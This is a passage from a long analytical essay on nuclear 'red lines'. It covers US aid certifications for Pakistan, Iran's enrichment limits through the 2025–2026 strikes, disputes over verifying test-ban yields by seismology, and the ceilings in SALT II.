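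The certificates give no reasons. Reagan (1987) repeats the law's two conditions in one sentence in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, and Bush (1989) uses the same sentence in a memorandum of the same title.

The certificates may even have been true if a "device" means a complete, assembled bomb. On that reading, a country with a tested trigger, a design and a store of weapons-grade uranium in separate buildings does not possess one. Nobody has shown that Pakistan had assembled a bomb before 1990. But the law was meant to stop Pakistan from getting close, and this reading let it get as close as it liked. The amendment was therefore incomplete, which is one of the four weaknesses of red lines described earlier. The Cranston draft would have closed much of the gap.

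The president judged whether Pakistan had crossed the line, and finding that it had would have hurt his own policy on Afghanistan. By 1987 the administration wanted to give Pakistan another $4 billion over six years, half of it for military purchases. MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) ranks the country third among recipients of American aid, after Israel and Egypt. The State Department feared that cutting aid would weaken Reagan's hand in talks with Moscow on Afghanistan. In 1985 the CIA had predicted that Zia would respond to a cut by helping the Afghan resistance less and working harder on the bomb.

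Adelman asked Reagan in November 1987 to delay that year's certificate and use the time to press Pakistan to stop enriching. Reagan signed it on 17 December. On the same day, a jury convicted Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani national who had tried to buy special steel and beryllium for the programme. Another law, the Solarz amendment, required the United States to cut off aid over illegal purchases like these. Reagan invoked the amendment in January 1988 and waived it in the same step, stating that Pakistan still honoured other "crucial nonproliferation criteria" (Reagan Library, 1988). Congressman James Leach had objected that the amendment put an administration in such a difficult position that a waiver became "virtually inevitable".

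### The cut-off of 1990

President George H. W. Bush issued the last certificate on 5 October 1989. A year later he could not issue another, and most American aid to Pakistan stopped.

Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so the United States no longer needed Pakistan as much. Norman Wulf, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had warned in December 1987 that the relationship would probably not survive the end of the war without real nuclear restraint. But Bush signed the 1989 certificate eight months after the withdrawal, so the withdrawal alone can't explain why the aid later stopped. Pakistan's nuclear programme had also advanced. By the time the two governments discussed how to restore the aid, Pakistan had finished bomb cores, the shaped pieces of uranium at the centre of a weapon.

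Those discussions are the best evidence of what the cut-off achieved. The NonPro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023) summarises a British file on a meeting in Islamabad. The Pakistanis told an American official that they had met two of Washington's three conditions for a new certificate, including a halt to making highly enriched uranium. They refused the third, destroying the cores, and blamed domestic politics. The cut-off came too late to recover what Pakistan had already made, but if the Pakistanis were telling the truth, it did bring a pause in production.

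Pakistan's refusal held up its purchase of F-16 fighters. Pressler told the Senate in 1995 that 28 of the aircraft remained undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995). Pakistan had already paid about $650 million for 17 of them. According to a text in govinfo, the government's document archive, a speaker in the Senate that year argued that the Pressler amendment "has not worked" because it punished one country in a regional arms race and left the others free to build.

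The penalty also shrank. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keep the Pressure on Pakistan's Bomb Program* criticised the Bush administration for sending Congress an aid request in 1991 without the Pressler provision. In 1992 the State Department defended limited commercial arms sales to Pakistan as legal, although the amendment says that "no military equipment or technology shall be sold". After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, in response to Indian tests, the United States added new sanctions. Congress then let the president waive the Pressler ban indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Washington needed Pakistan again, it lifted the sanctions it had imposed for the tests.

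Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, review a book by Nicholas Miller, who argues that much of the effect of American sanctions is on governments that never start a weapons programme because they expect to be punished. The reviewers mostly find this convincing. If he is right, judging sanctions only by countries like Pakistan, which went ahead regardless, makes them seem weaker than they are.

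### Iran: from zero to 20 per cent

The first limit set for Iran was no enrichment at all, which left little doubt about what would count as a breach. Britain, France and Germany negotiated a suspension in 2003 and 2004, but Iran restarted and in April 2006 announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 per cent. That July the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop, and in December it imposed sanctions. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

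On 27 September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. The line meant that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent to make one bomb after further enrichment. Netanyahu did not give a weight, and analysts settled on a threshold of roughly 240 kilograms of uranium gas, the form that goes through centrifuges.

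The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors weighed the stock, had reported that August that Iran had made 189 kilograms of this gas but held only 91, having set most of the rest aside to turn into a solid oxide for reactor fuel. By November 2013 Iran had made 410 kilograms, well over Netanyahu's amount, but held 196.

Netanyahu's threat seems to have influenced the form in which Iran kept its uranium more than the growth of its programme. The stock of gas never reached his line, and Iran probably took care to stay under it. But Iran had begun converting gas to oxide before the speech, and could have turned much of the oxide back into gas within months. It also kept installing centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to cross the line later.

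### Why 20 per cent is most of the way

Netanyahu's cartoon puzzled people because its marks read 70 and 90 per cent, and Iran had no uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The marks stood for progress towards a bomb's worth of material, and they were about right.

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share by removing the other atoms. Starting with a thousand atoms, centrifuges must remove about 965 of the others to bring the seven up to 20 per cent of what remains, but only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent.

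Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For P kilograms of product, made from F kilograms of feed and leaving W kilograms of waste, the work is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table applies this to a fixed amount of uranium-235, starting from natural uranium and leaving waste at 0.3 per cent.

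| Enrichment | Where the figure comes from | Atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 1,000 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 2015 agreement with Iran | 191 | 59% |
| 5% | Reagan's letter to Zia | 140 | 67% |
| 20% | Netanyahu's line | 35 | 89% |
| 60% | Iran from 2021 | 12 | 97% |
| 90% | Typical bomb material | 8 | 100% |

Enrichment percentages understate how much of the work towards 90 per cent a country has done. A country holding 20 per cent uranium has done about nine-tenths of it, and going from 60 to 90 takes less than a thirtieth of the total. Even Reagan's 5 per cent limit, which sounds strict, allowed two-thirds of the work. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the plant discards, but the pattern is the same. A limit on percentage therefore does little without a limit on quantity.

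### The 2015 agreement and after

In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers that for 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. It also removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted close inspection. The United States aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Washington had previously insisted on no enrichment, but it accepted a small, monitored amount in exchange for a limit that inspectors could check by weighing the uranium.

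The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within the enrichment limits, but in May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement, calling it too weak and too short, and restored American sanctions. The declarer of the red line therefore withdrew while the target was complying, whereas in the usual account of an eroding red line the target pushes and the declarer gives way.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300-kilogram limit on its enriched uranium stockpile and, within days, the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment. It resumed enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent that April, after sabotage at its Natanz plant. Iran announced these moves and called them reversible.

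Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, a paper for a hawkish Washington think tank, says Iran could escalate "horizontally", by accumulating more uranium at levels it had already reached, or "vertically", by enriching to 90 per cent. The first would bring little more than Western complaints, while the second risked an attack. Iran took the horizontal route. In May 2024 the IAEA put its stock at 142.1 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent and 751.3 kilograms at 20 per cent. These figures cover only the uranium in the gas, about two-thirds of its weight, so the 20 per cent stock alone was more than four times the amount at which Netanyahu had drawn his red line in 2012. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said Iran was probably one or two weeks from having enough material for a first weapon. By 13 June 2025 the 60 per cent stock had reached an estimated 440.9 kilograms,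 enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

### "No weapon" and "no capability"

Obama's red line was that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu's was that it must not get the capability to make one.

Hymans and Gratias, two political scientists, traced the disagreement to whether a country would test a bomb before building an arsenal. Netanyahu's position makes sense if a country can build a working arsenal without testing, because then having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb is practically the same as having the bomb. Obama's makes sense if a country that is ready to build an arsenal will test first and so reveal what it is doing. Hymans and Gratias thought Iran very unlikely to follow Israel in building an untested arsenal, and concluded that Obama's line was easier to defend.

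Lebovic finds much of this persuasive. Iran tests its missiles repeatedly, and would want to confirm that a bomb worked and show its enemies that it did. Keeping an untested arsenal secret also takes more agreement among leaders than Iran's divided government had. A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas earlier signs are ambiguous. Japan, for example, holds a large stock of bomb-usable material without building bombs. A red line set at an earlier stage can also backfire, because a government already treated as guilty has less to lose by continuing.

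The case for "no capability" is that if the outside world waits for proof of a weapon, it may be too late to do anything useful. A centrifuge plant is large and inspectors know where to look, but work on the bomb itself can be spread over small sites. Noronha argues that this work is far harder to find and destroy.

Pakistan did eventually test, which supports Hymans and Gratias's view that Israel is an unusual case. But the tests came in 1998, and a former official of the Pakistani body that manages the arsenal dates its first bomb that a fighter could carry to 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same official dates a cruder device to 1984. A government watching for a test would have been three years late for the bomb and 14 years late for the cruder device. Washington was also late when it used the word "possess" to define the limit. By the time it was willing to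 say that Pakistan had crossed that line, Pakistan had bomb cores that it would not destroy.

On this evidence, "no capability" is the better line for stopping a determined country, but it is more dangerous to enforce because it means attacking or punishing some countries that would never have built a bomb. "Capability" also has no natural threshold. Netanyahu had to choose one himself, which he drew with a marker pen, and Iran then had more than a decade to move beyond it.

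### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

In spring 2025 the Trump administration opened talks with Iran. Its envoy, Steve Witkoff, said in May that the United States could not allow even 1 per cent of an enrichment capability, which returned the American red line to zero enrichment. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and on 22 June American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. New talks began in early 2026, and on 28 February, while they were still under way, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad and were still arguing about enrichment and Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

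This could be called enforcement, because Israel and the United States had threatened force for years and then used it after Iran kept advancing its nuclear programme. Iran also lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, which sanctions had never achieved.

It is hard to identify which red line Iran crossed in June 2025. It had been over the zero-enrichment line for 19 years, and had long since passed Netanyahu's limit on the amount of uranium enriched to 20 per cent. It had not enriched to 90 per cent as a matter of policy. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, so by Washington's own account it had not crossed the "no weapon" line either.

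In August 2024 Noronha listed what might make Iran feel safe enough to try to build a bomb, including its air defences and the ability of Hezbollah, its Lebanese ally, to punish Israel. Within months Israel had badly damaged both. The attack on Iran came once it had become less risky, which explains its timing better than any threshold does. So the enrichment lines had failed as threats well before 2025, and the strikes look more like a preventive war than a penalty for crossing one of them. A tacit line at 90 per cent may have held, but Iran was bombed even though it stayed below that level.

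The June bombing also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors had previously been able to report Iran's uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram. In the months after the strikes, they could not confirm the location of the 440.9 kilograms that made up the most dangerous part of it.

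## Limits on nuclear test explosions

Lebovic argued for a red line at the finished weapon partly because nuclear tests are hard to mistake for anything else. That is true of a country's first full-sized bomb, but it is harder to tell how large a test was or whether a laboratory experiment slightly exceeded a limit. Governments have argued over both for decades.

Three treaties set the main limits on nuclear testing. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking this cap, probably wrongly. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and countries have complied with it better than one would expect of a treaty that has never entered into force.

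### From fallout to 150 kilotons

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections to tell small ones from earthquakes. The treaty drew a conspicuous line in Schelling's sense, because the limit depended on where a bomb exploded rather than on its size, and because other countries could detect the radioactive dust from a test in the air. The three signatories moved their tests underground. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

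The next limit was a cap on the size of test explosions. In 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had no agreement on strategic weapons ready for their Moscow summit, and both wanted something to sign. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 before the Soviets could reply, because he had learned overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. One of the negotiators recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that he had expected 100, 200 or 300.

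The 150-kiloton limit was arbitrary, since nothing special happens at that yield. It was also easy for both countries to accept, because it took effect only at the end of March 1976 and they could test larger warheads until then. The United States tested prototypes with yields two to seven times the limit, and the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied the data for the MX and Trident II missile warheads.

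A companion treaty of 1976 closed one gap by putting the same limit on individual "peaceful" explosions, such as those for digging canals, so that nobody could use them to test a bigger weapon. Because bombs don't always explode with the yield their designers predict, the negotiators also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision nicknamed the "whoops" clause.

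Both governments said they would observe the limit, but the United States did not ratify the treaties until 1990. Jimmy Carter preferred to go straight to a total ban, and Ronald Reagan objected that the limit could not be verified. Under the 1974 treaty, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of past tests only after ratification, so by refusing to ratify, the United States went without evidence that would have helped it verify the limit.

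### Estimating yield from a distance

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The first to arrive are usually P waves, which are compressions that travel through the body of the Earth. Seismologists measure the height of the wave, A, in nanometres, and the length of one cycle, T, in seconds. The magnitude is

m = log₁₀(A / T) + C

where C corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations and then convert magnitude into yield, using a formula fitted to explosions whose yields they already know. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives its general form, with Y as the yield in kilotons and a and b as constants:

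m = a + b·log₁₀(Y) + bias

The American government kept its own constants secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions in Nevada:

log₁₀(Y) = 1.25m − 4.95

The argument was about the bias term, the amount analysts must subtract from a Soviet test's magnitude before using the Nevada formula. American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests, most of them in Nevada, and of some French tests in the Sahara. Nevada is geologically young, and the rock deep under the test site is hot, perhaps even partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

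The United States had seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island where the rock absorbs less seismic energy than in Nevada. The formula used for Nevada tests put the yield at 300 kilotons.

### One magnitude, four yields

Suppose a Soviet test registers a magnitude of 6.1, slightly below the largest recorded at Semipalatinsk while the limit was in force. Without correction, 1.25 × 6.1 − 4.95 gives 2.675, and 10 to the power 2.675 is about 473 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Subtracting a bias of 0.45 lowers the magnitude to 5.65. The exponent is then 2.1125, which gives a legal yield of about 130 kilotons.

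| Bias subtracted | Where the value comes from | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula, uncorrected | 473 kt |
| 0.20 | US government's correction of 1977, according to Evernden and Marsh | 266 kt |
| 0.35 | Evernden and Marsh's fit for the Soviet Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya | 173 kt |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh's fit for Semipalatinsk | 130 kt |

Each extra 0.1 magnitude units of bias lowers the estimated yield by a quarter, so seismologists who differ by that amount can disagree about whether a superpower has broken a treaty.

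Two kinds of seismic evidence supported a value near the bottom of the table. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so yields estimated from them need no such correction. Evernden and Marsh compared P-wave and Rayleigh-wave yields for 33 Soviet tests. The uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times as large, and for Semipalatinsk the two sets agreed best at a bias of 0.45. Hot rock also slows P waves, and a calculation from their travel times gave 0.45 as well.

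A later calibration supports the same conclusion. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives the formula m = 4.48 + 0.79·log₁₀(Y) for part of the Semipalatinsk site, where m is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 6.1 then corresponds to about 112 kilotons. The data behind the formula include yields that Soviet scientists published in 1989, but leaving these out barely changes it, so the result doesn't depend on trusting them.

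### "Likely violation"

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force, which runs the network that monitors foreign tests, began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, but Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. This smaller correction was bound to make some legal tests near the limit look illegal. From 1981 the Reagan administration repeatedly told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

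The accusers also pointed to a rise in the largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk, from 5.8 to 6.2, about two years after the limit took effect. On the uncorrected Nevada formula, yields rose from 200 to 630 kilotons, which would suggest that the Soviets had started near the limit and then ignored it. With a bias of 0.45, they rose from about 55 to about 173 kilotons, which looks more like a country working its way up to the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions speculation that the Soviets had moved their larger tests to Semipalatinsk from the Arctic.

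The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* makes the opposite charge. It says that the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid challenging Moscow, and that tests that had looked like 300 kilotons suddenly complied. But the correction was needed. The Alaskan explosion had shown this nine years before the treaty, and Defense Department research had shown it again in the early 1970s. The correction adopted was only half as large as necessary. The suspicion is still reasonable in general, since changing the measure is one of the less noticeable ways to erode a red line.

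Even with the right correction, some Soviet tests still appear to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Using 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest since 1978, which they suspected reflected small errors in the formula or unusual rock. Other calculations, printed by the Office of Technology Assessment, put the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk from 1976 to 1986 between 140 and 161 kilotons, with an average just under 150. A country testing right up to the limit would produce roughly these results, because about half of its 150-kiloton explosions would measure slightly over. The same methods put roughly ten tests by each country, the United States and the Soviet Union, over the limit.

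Pentagon witnesses also misused the margin of error. The official accuracy was a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might therefore really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. A country that cheated couldn't control which way the error went. If the errors are independent, two such tests would both measure 150 or less about once in 1,600 attempts, and a weapons programme would probably want more than two tests.

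Testimony by William Burns, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, at a hearing in June 1988 showed that Washington was treating uncertainty about Soviet compliance as evidence of a violation. He said that the aim was to verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt and that Washington could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely" the Soviets were in violation, he added.

The Federation of American Scientists remarked in 1984 that it was tricky to accuse another country of violating a treaty one had refused to ratify. It also thought the alleged excess over the limit mattered little compared with the megaton-sized tests the limit had stopped.

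The charge led to no penalty, and the United States kept observing the limit. But it did lead to a demand for better verification before ratification, which further delayed a total ban. Van der Vink and Paine believe the delay was the purpose. They favoured a ban, so they are not neutral, but Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed one, described the same strategy in 1988. He wrote that the more time negotiators wasted on methods irrelevant to a total ban, the easier it would be to stave off demands for one.

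### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and technicians use the rate at which the cable shortens to calculate the wave's speed and then the yield. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could be as accurate once it was calibrated with explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. CORRTEX also needs the host's permission, so it is useless against a secret test.

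The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* reported that nuclear testing was moving up the agenda by March 1988 because a strategic arms agreement would probably not be ready for the next Moscow summit. The same thing had happened in 1974, but this time the two countries agreed that each would measure one explosion at the other's test site.

CORRTEX measured the yield of the American explosion in Nevada at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Distant Soviet instruments measured 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". American officials replied that the test had been within the limit. They were probably right, because the excess was well inside the method's margin of error, but they had been slower to make the same allowance for Soviet tests.

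The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated its yield as 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, using calibration curves from before the experiment. An on-site measurement at Semipalatinsk could also help correct yield estimates for earlier tests. Van der Vink and Paine report another check of the seismic method, against four of the yields the Soviets published in 1989. Estimates from recordings in Norway matched all four to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

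In February 1990 George H. W. Bush's first report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. The new rules, including on-site measurement for tests planned above 50 kilotons, came into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

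### Zero yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but doesn't define an explosion or set a minimum size. Early in the negotiations the nuclear powers wanted to exempt very small tests, but they disagreed on how small. Any limit was open to the question that Upton asked about 3.95 metres. In August 1995 the United States supported a ban with no exemption, and the other nuclear powers eventually accepted this "zero-yield" standard.

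The zero-yield standard depends on whether a chain reaction dies out or grows. Weapons laboratories squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives to study how it behaves. If each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one more to split, the reaction dies out. The nuclear powers regard these experiments, called subcritical, as legal. If the average exceeds one, the reaction grows, and the experiment is a forbidden test under the zero-yield reading, even if it releases less energy than the ordinary explosives around it.

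The 1974 limit was arbitrary but fairly easy to measure, while the 1996 limit is at a natural boundary that outsiders cannot observe. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1988 that some tests would always be too small for seismology to monitor with confidence. It thought that tests above 10 kilotons were easy to monitor even if the tester tried to hide them. It was much less confident about tests below one or two kilotons, partly because a tester could muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

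Whether this is a serious weakness depends on what a country can learn from a tiny test. Evernden and Marsh quote a 1977 letter in which Harold Agnew, who then ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told a congressman that secret tests below five or ten kilotons had relatively little military importance for either superpower.

American officials have nonetheless said since 2019 that Russia has probably broken the zero-yield standard, and have raised doubts about activity at China's test site, Lop Nur. Both governments deny any violation. As in the 1970s, the best means of settling the dispute depends on ratification. The treaty provides for on-site inspections that could help, but only once it is in force, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it. Eight of them have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India,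 Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it was matching the American position.

### Why the moratoria have mostly held

Self-imposed national moratoria serve in place of the treaty. Early moratoria did not last. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. It stopped again in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

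Two years later, a pair of tests in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive material. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called a protest meeting with two days' notice, and 5,000 people came. The movement that followed helped to close the Semipalatinsk test site in 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium on testing that October, and France stopped testing in April 1992.

The US Congress then imposed a nine-month testing halt on a reluctant President Bush. The law allowed up to 15 more tests and banned testing after 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India's 1998 tests met this relaxation condition, but the United States did not resume testing. It had also used none of the 15 permitted tests, and its last nuclear explosion was in September 1992. France resumed testing for a final series in 1995 and 1996 despite worldwide protests, and China carried out its last announced test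 in July 1996.

The law therefore can't be what has held the United States back since 1998. Self-interest explains more of its restraint. *Experts* (Losey 2025), an article for Defense News, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has data from more than a thousand explosions, and uses supercomputers and subcritical experiments to keep its warheads reliable, so it has little to gain from a new round of testing. Russia, which also has a long testing record, says it will test only if the United States does. China has more reason to test, since it has carried out only a few dozen tests and is expanding its arsenal. But a Chinese test large enough to be very useful would probably be detected, and would give Washington and Moscow an excuse to resume their own.

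SIPRI's *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* lists tests by seven countries. The latest were by India and Pakistan, within weeks of each other in May 1998. Neither country had signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Both faced sanctions and then declared their own moratoria on testing, which they have kept.

North Korea is the only country to have tested since, with six explosions from 2006 to 2017. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, and the tests grew larger. *Seismic detection of strong ground motions by MW5.6 North Korean nuclear explosion* gives seismic measurements for the last two, and the September 2017 explosion was about nine times as strong as the one a year before. The moratoria have worked best on countries that had already learned most of what they needed from testing. A test is worth far more to a country still trying to prove that it has a bomb, and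 other countries' restraint did not stop North Korea.

### "On an equal basis"

In late October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to conduct nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of War doesn't test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy regularly tests them without a nuclear explosion. Some people expected explosive tests, and others thought Trump meant missile tests, since Russia had just tested two nuclear-powered weapons. The vice-president and the defense secretary didn't clarify the order. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the plans involved no nuclear explosions.

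Trump then said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly. China's foreign ministry denied this and said China was keeping its moratorium. The Kremlin also denied it, but on 5 November Vladimir Putin told officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for a Russian test.

The accusation against China became more specific in February 2026. At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, an American official said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its work. China rejected the charge. The organisation that runs the 1996 treaty's monitoring network said it had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, both too weak for it to identify the cause. Rombach and Wirth's *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, published by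 the German research institute SWP, treats the claim as unconfirmed.

This dispute is harder to settle than the one of the 1980s, when everyone agreed that the Soviets had set off a bomb and argued only over its size, because the disagreement is now over whether there was a nuclear explosion at all. The phrase "on an equal basis" also raises the stakes by tying American restraint to what American officials believe their rivals are doing. If they conclude that Russia and China run tiny tests, the phrase could permit tiny American tests, and the limit would have moved from zero to "very little" without anyone amending the treaty.

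By autumn 2026 Washington was responding to suspected Chinese nuclear tests mostly through talks and better detection. American officials had asked China about the tests in confidential meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said that the experiment increased the country's ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the kind of muffled test that the United States accuses China of conducting.

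A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites. Such visits could make future tests harder to hide, though they would not by themselves show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. They could also give both governments some of the direct access that Washington and Moscow gained in 1988, after 12 years of arguing about magnitudes.

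## Ceilings on deployed strategic weapons

Since the early 1970s, Washington and Moscow have also limited how many strategic weapons they keep ready to use, meaning the long-range missiles and bombers with which each could strike the other's homeland. These ceilings are arbitrary numbers, like the 150-kiloton limit on tests. But launchers are easier to count than small nuclear tests are to detect, because silos, submarines and bombers are hard to hide from satellites.

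In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to loosen the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by announcing a new reading of it, but Congress stopped the administration from acting on that reading. In 1986 the United States openly exceeded the limits in SALT II. The last of the ceilings, in the New START treaty, expired in February 2026.

### The 131st bomber

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in 1979, though the Senate never voted on it. Ronald Reagan disliked the treaty but decided in 1982 not to "undercut" it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The treaty thus became a limit the United States imposed on itself, and Reagan would judge whether the Soviets had met his condition.

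One of the limits allowed each side 1,320 launchers, counting both missiles with several warheads and bombers armed with cruise missiles. The United States stayed within it by scrapping old submarines as new weapons arrived. By autumn 1986 it had exactly 1,320: 550 of these missiles on land, 640 in submarines and 130 of the bombers.

Reagan had already decided not to make room under the ceiling for another bomber. In a statement of 27 May (Reagan Library, 1986), he accused the Soviets of deploying a forbidden second new type of land-based missile, the SS-25, and of encoding the radio signals from their missile tests to prevent verification. He also cited a radar near Krasnoyarsk, which came under the ABM Treaty. He added that SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it.

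Reagan also complained that the ceilings were too high and applied to the wrong thing. In 1979 the United States had 550 land-based missiles with multiple warheads and the Soviet Union had about 600, but the treaty allowed each country 820. It limited launchers rather than warheads, and by Reagan's figures Soviet ballistic missile warheads had since risen from about 7,000 to over 9,000. These criticisms were fair, but they supported a lower ceiling on warheads, and Reagan used them to justify abandoning the treaty's ceilings. He offered a looser promise instead, that the United States would not deploy more launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union did if the threat did not change significantly.

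None of the breaches he listed involved exceeding a numerical ceiling. According to his statement, Soviet missile numbers were just under two of the ceilings. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* accused Moscow of exceeding the overall ceiling of 2,250 launchers by at least 250. But the Soviets had about 2,500 launchers when they signed the treaty, and they would have had to cut to 2,250 only if it had come into force.

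The White House planned the breach carefully. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, Poindexter reminded Reagan of his request for advance warning of any step that would end "technical observance" of the limits. That step would come when the 131st converted B-52 left the assembly plant, which was running ahead of schedule. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger passed on advice from the American ambassador to NATO to bring the bomber out before 11 December to avoid problems with the allies.

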